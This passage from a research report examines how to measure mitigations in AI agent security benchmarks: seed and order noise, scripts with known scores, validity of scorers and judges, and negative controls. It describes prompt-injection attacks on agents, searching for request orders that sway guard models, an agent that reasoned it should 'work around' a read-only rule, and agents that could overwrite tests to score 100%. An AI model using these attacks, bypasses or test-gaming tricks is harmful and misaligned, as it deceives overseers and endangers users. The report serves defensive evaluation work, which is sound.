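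ASB's sandwich defence, which repeats the user's request as in AgentDojo, shows how demanding this test is. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defence lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points with one seed and by 1.8 with another. Changing the seed altered 59 of 400 verdicts without the defence and 44 of 400 with it, so the margin is (59 + 44)/400, or 25.8 points. Both drops are smaller than the margin, so the test can't attribute either to the defence, though the defence may still have an effect.

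Bounite and Iklassov tested eighteen combinations of model and defence, and five passed. The table shows three of the passing combinations and two that failed. Instructional prevention is a warning around the task, and delimiters are markers that set the task apart.

| Model and defence | Change in ASR with two seeds (points) | Margin | Attributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, instructional prevention | −26.2 and −25.1 | 6.2 | yes |
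| Llama-3.1-8B, instructional prevention | −23.0 and −21.2 | 20.2 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B, delimiters | +18.0 and +20.5 | 8.0 | yes, as an increase |
| Qwen3-32B, sandwich | −18.5 and −16.0 | 21.0 | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sandwich | −4.5 and −1.8 | 25.8 | no |

The result for Qwen3-32B is probably too strict for randomly drawn seeds, since the defence lowered the ASR by at least 16 points and the undefended ASR varied by only 1.8 points over four seeds. But the sorted lists show that a change of order can push nearly all the verdicts it changes in one direction, as it did for 84 of the 93 that changed for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who wants a good result can also try several seeds and report the best. A worst-case test covers both possibilities, which a calculation of average noise would miss.

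A pass rules out only the measured kind of state as the reason for the effect's direction, and the arms might still differ in some other way. Some drops came partly from agents that stopped acting at all, which is a separate problem. A state other than the two the testers tried may change more verdicts. Instructional prevention on Llama-3.1-8B no longer passes if its margin is based on the largest influence between any two seeds.

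Some more invented numbers for the invoice agent illustrate the test. The payment rule raised the number of passing scenarios from 28 to 36 out of 40, an effect of 20 points. Suppose the testers list the tools in another order and get 27 passes without the rule and 36 with it, an effect of 22.5 points. If the new order changes five verdicts without the rule and two with it, the margin is 7/40, or 17.5 points, and both effects exceed it. If seven verdicts had changed without the rule instead of five, the margin would have been 22.5 points and the result would have failed the test with the same pass counts.

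### Orders that the testers draw

The testers can also control the order of the tools. In a keyed order, they draw a long random number, the key, and a program combines it with the identity of the case and the content of each tool to produce a code, then sorts the tools by code. Each case gets its own shuffle, which depends only on the key and the tools, so the hash seed no longer matters and a naming habit can't put one kind of tool first. When Bounite and Iklassov added keyed orders to ASB, a new hash seed changed no verdicts for any of the seven models. Before that, it had changed between 7 and 59 of 400 verdicts.

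The model has to see the tools in some order, and the key determines that order, so changing the key still changes verdicts, about 13.6% of them for Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage of using a key is that testers can draw several and average the results. They can publish a hash of the key list before the runs to show that they didn't pick favourable keys. Bounite and Iklassov recommend this but didn't do it for their own keys, which they drew at random and released afterwards.

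A simple formula gives the noise that remains. If an attack succeeds with probability p under a random key, two runs disagree on that case with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one verdict. If the cases vary independently, the standard deviation of an ASR averaged over K keys is therefore

√(I / 2nK)

where I is the average influence between two keys and n is the number of cases. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives 1.3 points with one key and 0.5 with eight.

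Bounite and Iklassov checked the independence assumption by comparing undefended agents with themselves, so that any difference had to be noise. With hash seeds, the variance of the attack success rate was 1.7 times the predicted value, because one seed reorders every list in the process at once. With a separate shuffle for each case, it was 0.9 times the predicted value.

The randomisation test checks whether an averaged effect could be due to chance. Suppose each arm is run six times, with a different key each time and no keys shared between arms. If the mitigation does nothing, any six of the twelve runs could equally have been labelled "with" and the other six "without", which gives 924 possible assignments. The p-value is the share of these assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, so it can't be smaller than 2/924, or about 0.2%.

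One arm may still, by chance, draw keys more favourable to the attacker. This happened to the defended arm in the first comparison of the sandwich defence on Llama-3.1-8B. The undefended model's ASR was 1.6 points higher under that arm's keys than under the other six, so a drop of 4.8 points appeared as one of 3.2. Matched keys remove this problem, because both arms run under the same keys and the testers subtract one ASR from the other for each key. If the mitigation does nothing, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. With eight keys there are 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs, and a drop under every key gives a two-sided p-value of 2/256, or about 0.8%.

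Bounite and Iklassov fixed their design in advance and tested the sandwich defence under eight fresh keys. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell under every key, by 3.5 to 6.0 points and by 4.8 on average. The p-value was 1.6% after correcting for testing two models. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average difference was +0.3 points, which the test couldn't distinguish from zero. So the defence seems to help Llama-3.1-8B a little on average over random tool orders, though the margin test can't rule out an order that reverses the effect.

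| Test | What it guarantees | What it needs | Runs in these examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin test | The effect keeps its sign in any state that changes no more verdicts than the measured change | Arms that differ only in the mitigation and the varied state | 4 |
| Randomisation test | A limit on how often a useless mitigation appears to work | Independent random keys for every run; runs that are otherwise alike | 12 |
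| Matched test | The same limit, without the luck of different keys in each arm | The same random keys in both arms; independent, symmetric differences if the mitigation does nothing | 16 |

To compare the power of the tests, Bounite and Iklassov planted artificial effects by making randomly chosen attacks fail in one arm. For Llama-3.1-8B, the randomisation test with six keys per arm detected a planted effect of 3 points in all 2,000 trials. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, detected it in 29.5% of trials with one run per arm. The margin test did not detect any planted effect of 10 points or less. One run of the 400 cases took between half an hour and 2.4 hours of graphics-chip time, so the eight-key comparison takes about 8 to 38 hours. That is practical for a small open model, but a large agent on long tasks could need far more time.

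Extra runs help only if something varies between them. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) argues, for agent security tests, that identical requests to a deterministic server replay one result and should not count as new observations. If the invoice agent ran on such a server with one tool order, its five runs per scenario would be copies of a single run. Using a different key for each run would make requiring five correct runs a stricter test than requiring one.

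### A guard model can depend on order too

The order of information can also affect the mitigation itself. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven language models 98 proposed tool calls, each with the policy and the conversation, and asked them to allow the call, block it or ask the user. They then shuffled the parts of each request without changing a word. Six of the models changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of the proposals, and the most stable, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so on 7%. Repeating a request in the same order changed the decision for at most 4 of 97 proposals.

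Sensitivity to order matters more for a guard than for a benchmark, because whoever submits a request may control its order and could look for one that gets approval. In the three most stable models, every decision that changed switched between allowing and blocking. One remedy is to show the guard three keyed orders and act only if all the answers agree. Other requests are refused or passed to a person. This cut contradictory decisions from 3%–47% of proposals to at most 2%. It takes three model calls instead of one, and the guard reached no decision on 5% to 65% of proposals, depending on the model. The experiment had no correct answers to compare with, so it measured only whether the guards were consistent.

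### Reruns and rewordings

The Noise Floor Audit, published by Chen and colleagues in August 2026, uses 150 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model must produce the right function calls for a request. The tasks involve no attacker, and the program checks the calls without executing them. In ten reruns at temperature 0, the share of tasks whose verdict changed at least once ranged from 0.7% to 2.7% across three hosted models.

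Chen and colleagues then reworded the requests in four ways that should not matter: removing extra spaces, putting labels around the request, adding a general instruction to use the tools, or adding one to answer with a function call. Average scores moved by at most about two percentage points, but which tasks passed changed. They report that the median variation was 11 to 58 times larger under rewording than on reruns.

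That ratio is misleading because it compares how much individual tasks vary under rewording with how much the whole score varies on reruns. An average over 150 tasks varies about 12 times less (√150) than a single task, so this mismatch alone could produce a ratio of 12. The paper's appendix also reports how much individual tasks vary on reruns, and warns that variation in individual tasks and in the whole score are not directly comparable. With the task-level figures, the ratio falls to between 1 and 4.5.

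A task's result can differ between two runs only by −1, 0 or 1, so when the average score hardly changes, the squared standard deviation of these differences is about the share of tasks whose result changed.

| Hosted model | Tasks that ever changed in ten reruns | Verdicts changed between two reruns (calculated) | Verdicts changed between two wordings (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
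| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.7% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Rewording clearly matters for two of the models, but for Llama-3.3-70B it changed no more verdicts than a plain rerun did. Chen and colleagues advise benchmark teams to use fewer repeated runs and more varied wording. That seems sensible for short tasks like these, though the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the headline ratio.

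### Why hosted agents may vary more

Repeated runs matter more in ASB, where identical reruns through Google's commercial services changed 13.8% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts and 8.1% of Gemini 4 Argon's. Bounite and Iklassov could not separate the effect of the hash seed from variation of this size.

The most likely explanation is that an ASB agent works through several steps while Chen and colleagues' tasks need only one, but this is an inference, because the models and tests also differ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), based on 60,000 runs of coding agents, supports this explanation. Those runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and small differences grew into different ways of solving the task. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

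But the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. No verdict changed when Bounite and Iklassov reran 35 AgentDojo cases with the same two Gemini models, even though an AgentDojo agent also works in steps. Perhaps few of those cases were borderline. Reasoning before acting may matter too. In the AgentDojo tests in *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two runs of the same case agreed 90% to 99% of the time without reasoning and 65% to 94% with it. Running one hosted model on both kinds of task, with the same settings, would help separate these explanations.

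Model-based mitigations add variation of their own. *Ajar* (2026) scores how much privilege various defences leave open, without running an agent. Three runs on identical input gave one defence, AC4A, scores of 0.111, 0.136 and 0.096, and single runs could reverse the order of defences with similar averages. A deterministic rule such as the invoice agent's does not add this variation, although the agent it protects may still vary.

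### How far the findings reach

Most of the evidence on hash seeds comes from ASB, with open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters. In AgentDojo the seed affects what the agent sees in only 35 of 726 cases, and it changed 6 of those 35 verdicts for Llama-3.1-8B. There seems to be no independent replication yet.

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in commercial models in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*. They kept ASB's tool order fixed and gave the attacker's tools harmless-sounding names, so that DNSPoisoning became DNSConfiguration. The ASR, which counted only attacks in which the agent called the tool and never refused, rose by 11.7 points for GPT-5-mini and 13.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent can reasonably take a tool's name into account, so the name isn't content-free in Bounite and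 Iklassov's sense. But a real attacker is unlikely to call a tool DNSPoisoning, so ASB's original names may make agents look safer than they are.

Karamchandani and colleagues also had two arms with identical inputs in another benchmark, MCPTox. GPT-5-mini's ASR differed by 2.1 points between the arms, each of which had three runs of 203 cases. Many published effects are not much larger. The ASB paper reports 39 effects of its three prompt defences, each as a single value, and Bounite and Iklassov calculate a median size of 2.75 points. According to them, *Attack success rate is not a number* (Pathade, Pawar and Patil, 2026) found that most papers on agent security report neither variance nor repeated runs, and that single runs can rank defences wrongly.

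TARE covers only the state that the testers think to declare. In the InjecAgent control, two servers with identical settings and the same hash seed disagreed on 116 of 397 verdicts, although each repeated its own results exactly. One had compiled the model's computations when it started, and the other had loaded them from a cache. Bounite and Iklassov suspect that the servers chose different kernels, but they did not isolate the cause. Few teams would think to list a compilation cache in a manifest, and the testers would have missed the difference if they had used only one server.

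## How can we tell that the benchmark detects unsafe behaviour?

A scorer can be wrong on every run even if its results repeat exactly and hold under any order of the tools. If the harness for the invented invoice agent read the balance of the wrong account, it would never record a payment to the attacker, and the agent would pass the hard gate whatever it did. A benchmark team can check for such errors with known-answer agents, which are scripts whose correct score the team knows in advance, just as a laboratory checks its scales with known weights.

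### What a score is supposed to mean

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability that the testers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Both can fail in either direction. For task validity, a shortcut lets an incapable agent pass, and an impossible task makes a capable one fail. In the invoice benchmark, a harness that cuts off the planted instruction breaks task validity, because the agent then passes without resisting anything. A scorer that relies on the agent's closing message breaks outcome validity.

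Their clearest example is τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something that can't be done, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. The scorer counts such a task as solved if the database ends up unchanged. An agent that returns nothing therefore passes 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The paper treats this as a failure of task validity in one place and of outcome checks in another. Both descriptions fit, because an agent can pass without being able to apply the ticket rules, and an unchanged database doesn't show whether it applied them.

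Safety benchmarks are especially prone to passing an agent that does nothing, because doing nothing is often the safe action. Such an agent always has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, by definition.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. SWE-Lancer, a test of software engineering, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could overwrite without the password, so an agent could insert a test that always passes and score 100%. In OSWorld, websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks and made a leading agent look 28 percentage points worse than it was.

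CVE-Bench is closer to this subject because it scores attacks on web applications. In one attack, the agent works out what a database contains from the delays that a SLEEP command causes. The scorer looked for SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, which inflated the success rate by about 33 points. Another scorer was meant to check whether the agent had made the application contact a forbidden server, but the agent could pass by contacting that server directly. The developers noticed because agents passed this check in every trial run. In a test of a safety control, scorers like these would count failed attacks as successes and make the agent look less safe than it is.

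### Four agents with known scores

Four short scripts would catch many of these faults in the invoice benchmark. The first has the answer key and pays the right supplier, copying the account number from the invoice. The second pays every account it reads about, including the attacker's. The third refuses every payment and says so, and the fourth returns an empty reply. Each script runs in the same harness as the real agent, in both arms.

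| Script (invented example) | Passes without / with the rule | Scenarios with an unapproved payment, without / with the rule | What a different score would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 40 / 39 | 0 / 0 | Fewer passes: an impossible scenario, or a scorer that rejects correct work |
| Reckless | 0 / 39 | 40 / 0 | Fewer than 40: the scorer misses some payments. More than 0: the rule isn't connected to every payment route |
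| Declining | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Any passes: the scorer treats the absence of harm as success |
| Silent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Any passes: empty output counts as success. Inconclusive runs: the harness confuses inaction with a crash |

With the rule in place, the answer-key script passes only 39 scenarios, because the rule rejects the account number written with spaces. No agent that copies the number as written could do better, so the mitigation causes this failure, not the model. Scripts take so little compute that the team can run them every day on the development scenarios, where it can still fix the problems they reveal.

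With the rule, the reckless script also passes 39 scenarios, three more than the real agent, which leaves three tasks unfinished. These passes are correct, since each supplier got its money and nobody else was paid. But they show that the pass rate with the rule depends little on the model's judgement. The harness should therefore also log attempted payments, which would number 40 in each arm for this script.

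If some invoices in a benchmark are entirely fraudulent, the declining and silent scripts would correctly pass those cases. The team should publish the scripts' score as the baseline that a real agent has to beat.

### What the scripts showed in NAQD Env

*NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) reports checks of this kind for a benchmark of selective withdrawal. The agent has prepared actions, each of which depends on facts or permissions that can change. Suppose one action needs a certificate, a second needs either the certificate or a separate approval, and a third needs neither. If the certificate lapses, the agent should suspend the first and leave the others alone. At every step, the agent chooses one of eight options for each action, such as proceed, verify or withdraw, and a program compares its choices with a reference policy. The actions never run, but a simulated gate can either let unsafe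 proposals through or block them. An episode is exact if every choice matches the policy and the agent reports the illegitimate events it should.

The script with the answer key was exact in all 180 episodes. These episodes came from running 30 scenarios with three prompts and two gate settings, so they represent at most 30 independent cases. A reckless script that always proceeds made unsafe proposals in all 30 scenarios. These proposals led to violations in every scenario with the gate off and in none with it on. Because the proposals were the same in both settings, the benchmark can distinguish an attempt from its result. The declining script caused no violations but was exact in none of the 30 scenarios. Abouzahra does not report testing a script that gives no answer, although the scoring rules count a missing answer as a mismatch.

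The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answer key and the grader share the same policy code. An error in that code would affect both in the same way, and the script would still score 180. An earlier code review found that in 9 of 100 diagnostic cases, an action could resume while a separate stop order still applied. Replaying the answer key would probably not have revealed this. Expected answers written by hand are a better check, and the released code includes tests that use them for particular cases.

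Scripts also can't show whether a benchmark detects differences between real models. Three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters produced one exact episode in 3,150, and in the main results none withdrew more than 6% of the actions it should have. The models may be bad at this task, or something else, such as the limit of 384 output tokens per step, may have limited their performance. After Abouzahra fine-tuned the smallest model on the task, it withdrew 63% to 86% of those actions. That comes close to a positive control, a condition in which the effect is known to occur, though the fine-tuned model also ran at higher numerical precision.

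One of the diagnostics is misleading on its own. None of the three original models wrongly withdrew any of 34 actions that still had valid support, but these models hardly ever withdrew anything. A script that never withdraws an action would get the same perfect result.

### Runs that measured nothing

Bounite and Iklassov found a simpler fault by accident. ASB's software opens each conversation with two system messages, a format that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B don't accept. In four runs the server rejected all 400 requests, and ASB reported an ASR of 0% each time. The models never received the attacks, but ASB records only successful or failed attacks, so it counted the rejected requests as failed attacks.

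A mitigation can cause the same fault in some cases. When Bounite and Iklassov tested ASB's delimiters on Mistral-Nemo-12B, the server rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 cases, compared with 4 without the defence. ASB gave an ASR of 30.0% with delimiters and 30.5% without, so the defence appeared to have almost no effect. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the ASR rose from 30.3% to 35.6% with delimiters. The increase doesn't pass their margin test, but it shows that the defence can look neutral or harmful depending on how rejected requests are scored. ASB's rule also gives developers a perverse incentive, because a defence that made the server reject every request would get an ASR of 0%.

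Their remedy is the inconclusive verdict, which also covers crashes of the test software and runs cut off before the first action. A report then needs to give the share of inconclusive runs beside each attack success rate. If the agent received the request and made no tool call, the run counts as a failed attack, because the benchmark did measure the agent's response.

Inaction still needs to be measured separately, because a mitigation can lower the ASR by stopping the agent from working. Instructional prevention, which puts a warning around the task, reduced the share of cases in which Mistral-Nemo-12B called any tool from 95% to 41%. In 76 of the 110 attacks that the warning stopped, the agent called no tools. Among the cases in which the agent did act, the ASR still fell from 33% to 12%, so the warning seems to have helped there too. Bounite and Iklassov recommend reporting both the share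 of cases with a tool call and the ASR among those cases.

### Attacks the agent never met

A run can be conclusive without showing whether the agent would resist an attack. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) tests web agents on multi-stage attacks. In one, the agent shops online, gets an error at the checkout, searches a forum for help and finds an attacker's post telling it to upload its session data. A script marks the attack as successful if the attacker's server received the live session data. An agent that gave up at the checkout error would never see the post, but its run would still count as resisted. Another attack makes two agents hand a task back and forth until the system crashes. This can't work on a single agent, so an attack success rate of 0% for a single agent would not show that it was cautious.

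A low attack success rate (ASR) needs to be reported with an exposure rate, the share of runs in which the attack text reached the agent. InjecAgent guarantees exposure by starting each case after the agent has received the text. If the harness in the invented invoice benchmark cut off the planted instruction in 10 of the 40 scenarios, the nine successful attacks without the rule would still give an ASR of 22.5%, but the success rate among attacks that reached the agent would be 30%.

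If the mitigation filters what the agent reads, the harness should record whether the tool returned the attack text before any mitigation changes the output. If testers record exposure after filtering, they will leave out runs in which the filter deleted the planted instruction, which removes the filter's successes from the result.

### Tools that report work they haven't done

All of this assumes that the simulated tools work as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) checked that assumption in four benchmarks. In MedAgentBench, an agent works with a simulated system of patient records. When it sends a request to change a record, the software replies that the request was executed successfully but changes nothing. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. In the 150 tasks that require a change,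 the graders treat the success message as evidence that the change happened and never read the record afterwards. The score therefore measures only whether the request had the right content.

AgentDojo has 25 tools that change the simulated environment, and at least 5 of them do not work as described. For example, an agent that tries to turn off a recurring payment gets a message that the transaction has been updated, but the payment still recurs. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim that any of these faults changed a published score.

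Bellibatlu and colleagues showed that a scorer can reward actions that depend on a faulty tool. A tool in the telecom part of tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, adds mobile data to a customer's line. Its description requires the line to be active, but somebody had disabled that check in the code. The team built 1,120 action sequences that suspend a line, add data and reactivate it, one for each task whose reference solution uses the tool. The scorer gave all of them full marks with the faulty tool and failed all of them once the tool was repaired. The number of sequences doesn't measure how often agents do this, and none of the reference solutions triggers the fault.

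Known-answer agents would miss such problems. On MedAgentBench, a script with the answer key would send the right requests and get full marks without changing any records. The tools need separate tests, in which a program saves the state, calls the tool, saves the state again and compares the difference with the tool's description. The program should also make calls that the tool ought to refuse. These tests can miss faults too. When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted faults to test their checker, it missed most of them, usually because no test call triggered the fault.

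### Final state, tool calls or a judge

A scorer can check the final state, check the tool calls, or give a transcript to a language model to judge. The final state is the best evidence of harm that leaves a trace, but it may not show what happened along the way. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues in which 8% to 17% of state-changing calls in tau2-bench's airline domain broke the policy even though the final state was correct. Tool calls also show attempts that a mitigation blocked, so the scorer has to record whether each call went through.

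Im measured how far three scoring methods disagree, using 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench's airline and retail domains. State scoring compared the final database and the required actions with an answer key. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the transcript without the policy. A write check tested only whether the database changed in tasks that called for a change and stayed the same in the others. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored an episode twice, but it agreed with state scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. The judge was the more lenient of the two in nearly all their disagreements, passing 929 of the 1,007 episodes that state scoring failed.

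To find out which method was right, Im had two people label 120 of the episodes. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy protected, and 55 that were fully correct.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on whether the task was done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
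| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Write check | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
| State scoring | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |

A team could report almost any safety record for the same agent by choosing its judge. The policy document made no real difference to the small model's judgements, but it made the strong model fail most of the good work as well as all the bad work.

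The write check's perfect result on the 11 episodes with forbidden changes is weak evidence that the check works, because Im counted an episode among the 11 only if it contained an unexpected change, which is what the check detects. It caught 24 of the 53 episodes in which the annotators judged the decision to change data to be wrong, and most of those it missed had an expected change with the wrong content or timing. The check would be useless for the invoice agent, because every scenario calls for a payment and the check would pass a payment to the attacker. A useful check for that agent has to compare the account number and the amount.

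The choice of evaluator also affects what a team learns about a mitigation. Im tested a control in which a second model had to approve each change to the database but received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode, a customer asked for a legitimate change to an order whose status appeared at character 950 of a tool's reply. The second model rejected the change five times, and the control then ended the episode. State scoring marked the episode as a failure, but the judge, which had read a polite conversation, marked it as a pass. A team using only that judge would not have learned that its control was blocking a legitimate request.

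### Checking a judge against people

Code can't detect some failures by comparison, such as a reply that reveals a customer's circumstances in the agent's own words. A team then needs a judge, and Zhu and colleagues ask for evidence that the judge is accurate, is consistent and agrees with people. Consistency is the easiest of the three to show, but Im's judge was very consistent and still often wrong.

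Im's procedure for the human labels is a reasonable model. The 120 episodes came from both domains, all settings of the controls and various patterns of disagreement between evaluators, and the results were weighted to represent all 2,160. The annotators didn't see any evaluator's verdict. They answered separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy and whether its decision to change data was right. The annotators were Im and a colleague from the same organisation, so they were less independent than outsiders would have been.

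People also disagree, which limits what a judge can be checked against. Im's annotators agreed on task correctness in 84% of episodes but on policy compliance in only 65%. Agreement on policy rose to 74% after they met to clarify the criterion, and they settled the remaining differences together. An evaluator that called every episode compliant would have matched the final policy labels 69% of the time. None of the four methods that Im ran on all the episodes, including the judge with the policy, did better. Any judge should have to beat this constant answer, which is the equivalent of the silent agent.

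False passes and false failures should be reported separately. Im estimates that in 40% of all episodes the judge passed behaviour that people would have failed, and that in 2% it failed behaviour that people would have passed. False passes are more dangerous for a hard gate, and measuring their rate requires a sample with many real violations. A judge that misses a quarter of all violations would still have about a 4% chance of catching every one in a random sample of 11. The reckless script can easily produce more violations, but its blunt transcripts may be easier to judge than those of a real agent that has been persuaded to do something unsafe.

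## Why does a mitigation's effect need a negative control?

A scorer can detect every violation without showing why an agent committed none. Suppose the company tests its invoice agent with two language models, A and B. The agent and both models are hypothetical. With the payment rule on, each model passes 36 of the 40 scenarios and never pays an unapproved account, but their results differ when the rule is off.

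| Scenarios out of 40 (invented example) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with the rule | 36 | 36 |
| Passed without the rule | 28 | 35 |
| Paid an unapproved account with the rule | 0 | 0 |
| Paid an unapproved account without the rule | 9 | 0 |

Only model A's results are evidence that the rule prevented anything. Model B ignored the planted instructions even without the rule, so the rule had nothing to stop, and the one extra pass is probably luck. The rule might still protect model B against a cleverer attack, but these scenarios don't test that.

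The effect of a mitigation is a difference between two arms:

effect = (result with the mitigation) − (result without it)

For model A, the rule raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points and lowers the share of scenarios with an unapproved payment by 22.5 points. For model B, the pass rate changes by 2.5 points and the share with an unapproved payment stays the same. Chance alone can produce a difference, so an effect also needs a measure of its uncertainty.

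### What must be the same in both arms

The subtraction isolates the mitigation's effect only if the testers change nothing else. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) points out that this includes the harness. *REDAgentBench* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 1,661 attack cases for agents. According to a technical blog's summary, one model took the harmful action in 69.9% of cases with a harness called Hermes and in 61.1% with Codex. A team that changed its harness while adding a mitigation could mistake that 8.8-point difference for the mitigation's effect.

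Both arms should also run in the same period. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on models that read text and images, and measured a drift of up to 10 points between collection periods. In four settings, the gap between two versions of a test was 33 to 60 points when the versions ran on different days, and 23 to 49 points when they ran in a single campaign. Alternating between the arms, scenario by scenario, spreads any change at the provider over both.

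*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) adds one component at a time to the control system of a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates liquids. The first configuration uses simple controllers, and the second uses a stronger predictive one. In the third, a language-model agent sets the predictive controller's targets. The fourth adds a safety gate that simulates each proposed target 30 minutes ahead and blocks it if it would break a limit. All four are tested on the same scenarios and random seeds, so comparing the third and fourth isolates the gate's effect.

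Rosenthal also included a baseline without an agent. When the plant only had to recover from a disturbance, the agent's accumulated error was about ten times that of the predictive controller, so that job may be best done without an agent. A one-line change to the agent's prompt also removed a fault that the gate had only contained. The fault appeared in 6 of 10 runs before the change and in none afterwards. The measured benefit of a mitigation therefore depends partly on the quality of the agent in the comparison arm.

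Events during the runs may differ between the arms, since a mitigation works by changing them. If the rule blocks a payment and the agent then runs out of tool calls, the rule caused that failure, as long as both arms had the same tool-call limit.

### Where negative controls come from

Biologists have long used negative controls in experiments, and Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) recommend them to epidemiologists in *Negative Controls*. A biologist who thinks an ingredient causes a reaction can leave the ingredient out, inactivate it, or look for an effect it could not produce. If the result appears anyway, something else is causing it. In one of their examples, older people vaccinated against flu died less often than unvaccinated people during the flu season, but also before it started, when the vaccine could not have helped. Healthier people were probably more likely to get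 vaccinated.

All of these checks also apply to agents. Leaving out the payment rule gives the no-mitigation arm. Replacing it with an inactive version of similar form gives a sham mitigation, which should have no effect. The rule also shouldn't change how often the agent abandons a task before it tries to pay, and it didn't in the invented results at the start of the report.

If a drug trial compares a new drug with an established one and finds no difference, both may have worked or neither may have. The established drug's reputation doesn't show which, because trials of accepted drugs for conditions such as depression often fail to show an advantage over placebo, as ICH E10 (2000), a guideline on choosing control groups, notes. Adding a placebo group helps resolve this. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial had what the guideline calls assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish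 an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

The same problem arises when two guard models each let through 2% of attacks. The attacks may have been too weak to succeed against any agent, and only an arm without a guard would show this. The established drug in the three-group trial is a positive control. A benchmark also needs a positive control, and the reckless script from the previous section can serve as one.

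| Condition | For the invoice agent (invented) | Rival explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| No-mitigation arm | The rule is off | The agent would have been safe anyway |
| Sham mitigation | The same check runs at the same point, but its list contains every account | The extra step or delay caused the improvement |
| Positive control | A script that pays every account, with the rule off and on | The test can't detect harm, or can't detect protection |
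| Benign counterparts | The same invoices without the planted instruction | The rule protects the company by blocking everything |

A sham control adds little when testing a deterministic rule, because the rule doesn't affect the agent until it blocks a call. A sham matters much more for a warning in the prompt, where any extra paragraph might change the agent's behaviour. For a guard model, a fair sham blocks the same share of calls as the guard, but at random. If the sham lowers the attack success rate (ASR) as much as the guard does, the guard's choice of which calls to block contributes nothing to the reduction.

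### A policy reminder and a neutral text

*REDAgentBench* includes a sham of this kind. Chen and colleagues replayed cases that had already ended in harm, adding either a reminder of the specific policy that applied, a "self-reminder" or, as the sham, a neutral text. According to the blog's summary of the paper, the policy reminder cut the rate of confirmed violations by 74.19 percentage points and prevented 368 of 434 harmful actions. The self-reminder helped moderately. The neutral text had no meaningful effect, so the content of the policy reminder mattered.

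The drop applies only to cases chosen because the agent had failed them, and such cases tend to go better on a second try even without a mitigation. Suppose an attack succeeds in half of all runs by chance. If testers select the cases in which it succeeded once and run them again, the ASR falls from 100% to 50% although nothing has changed. The figures suggest that this happened here on a small scale. Preventing 368 of 434 harmful actions is a reduction of 85%, so a drop of only 74 points implies that about one in eight selected cases ended harmlessly in the baseline too. A fresh baseline on the same cases removes this bias from the comparison, but the cases are still not typical.

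The reminder also named the constraint that the agent was about to break. A developer who writes a prompt in advance usually doesn't know which constraint that will be. The blog concludes that a general policy in an instruction file works far less well than a specific reminder. This is plausible, but none of the replay conditions it describes tested a general policy.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested a general policy on 100 coding cases in which the agent encounters a read-only file. Without a written policy, the unwanted behaviour occurred in 87% to 94% of cases, but this result was hard to interpret because an agent could have mistaken the restriction for a broken permission. The researchers reran the same cases with project instructions that banned editing such files or changing their permissions.

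| Model | Overeagerness score without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.75 | 1.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.79 | 1.26 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.78 | 1.89 |

The policy stopped GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro from bypassing permissions, but it did not stop Kimi K3. In one case, the agent acknowledged the rule, reasoned that it therefore had to "work around it", and tried several tricks with the version-control software. All three models scored about the same without the policy, so a team that tested the mitigation on only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about another.

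### When the baseline has too few failures

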